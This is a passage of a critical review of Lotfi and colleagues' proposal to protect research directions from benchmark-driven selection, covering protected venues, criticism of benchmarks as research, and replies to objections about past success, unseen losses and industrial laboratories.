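Lotfi and colleagues want to change institutions as well as selection rules. They propose venues and funding for communities with their own standards of progress, and they want reviewers to value work that undermines a core assumption even if it offers no replacement yet. They also think that criticism of benchmarks should count as research and that the best peer reviews should be citable publications. They reply to several objections, some much more strongly than others.

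One objection is that benchmark-driven research has been so successful that nothing needs fixing. Lotfi and colleagues reply that benchmarks could select neural networks only because other people had kept working on them. The history of neural networks supports this, but it also shows that a field that relied heavily on benchmarks still had room for those people. That history is a good reason to keep supporting such work, but weaker evidence that it now gets too little support.

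They add that past success is a poor guide to a new kind of question. Researchers can check whether a picture contains a bird, but they do not agree on what it means for an AI system to be safe or to share human values. Critics answer that such questions need more measurement. Lotfi and colleagues accept this, and object only to letting a score decide which research survives before anyone has shown that it tracks the real goal. That reply holds for any benchmark whose connection to the goal is uncertain. It is weaker for digit recognition or weather forecasts, where researchers largely agree about what a good answer is.

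Critics also point out that nobody can see innovations that never happened, so the claimed losses are impossible to check. Lotfi and colleagues reply with a comparison to endangered species. The comparison justifies some insurance but doesn't show how much, and a conservationist at least knows that the species exists. Automated research makes the objection easier to answer than they suggest. Unlike an extinct species, an abandoned approach can be revived to see what happens, provided the laboratory saved the agent's code and notes.

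Protected venues might also shelter bad work. Lotfi and colleagues admit that nobody can reliably tell a neglected good idea from one that deserves neglect. They would still require protected work to be excellent by some standard, limit how long the protection lasts, and track the results. This is a good answer in outline, because a time limit limits the damage from a mistake and a record of results can improve the next decision. But they do not specify how long the protection should last or what result would end it early, which are the details Lakatos and Feyerabend disagreed about.

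The last objection is that rich industrial laboratories already ignore benchmarks when they want to and have the money to wait for results. Lotfi and colleagues reply that a few companies would then decide which questions get attention, and might neglect those that benefit the public but earn no money. This is a reasonable complaint about who holds the power to choose, but it does not defend the fifth premise against the objection, because a new approach that a patient company supports for commercial reasons still survives. The greater danger to new approaches is that the companies' choices will not be independent. If their agents have similar judgement and their managers watch the same scores, the companies may all drop the same approach at about the same time.
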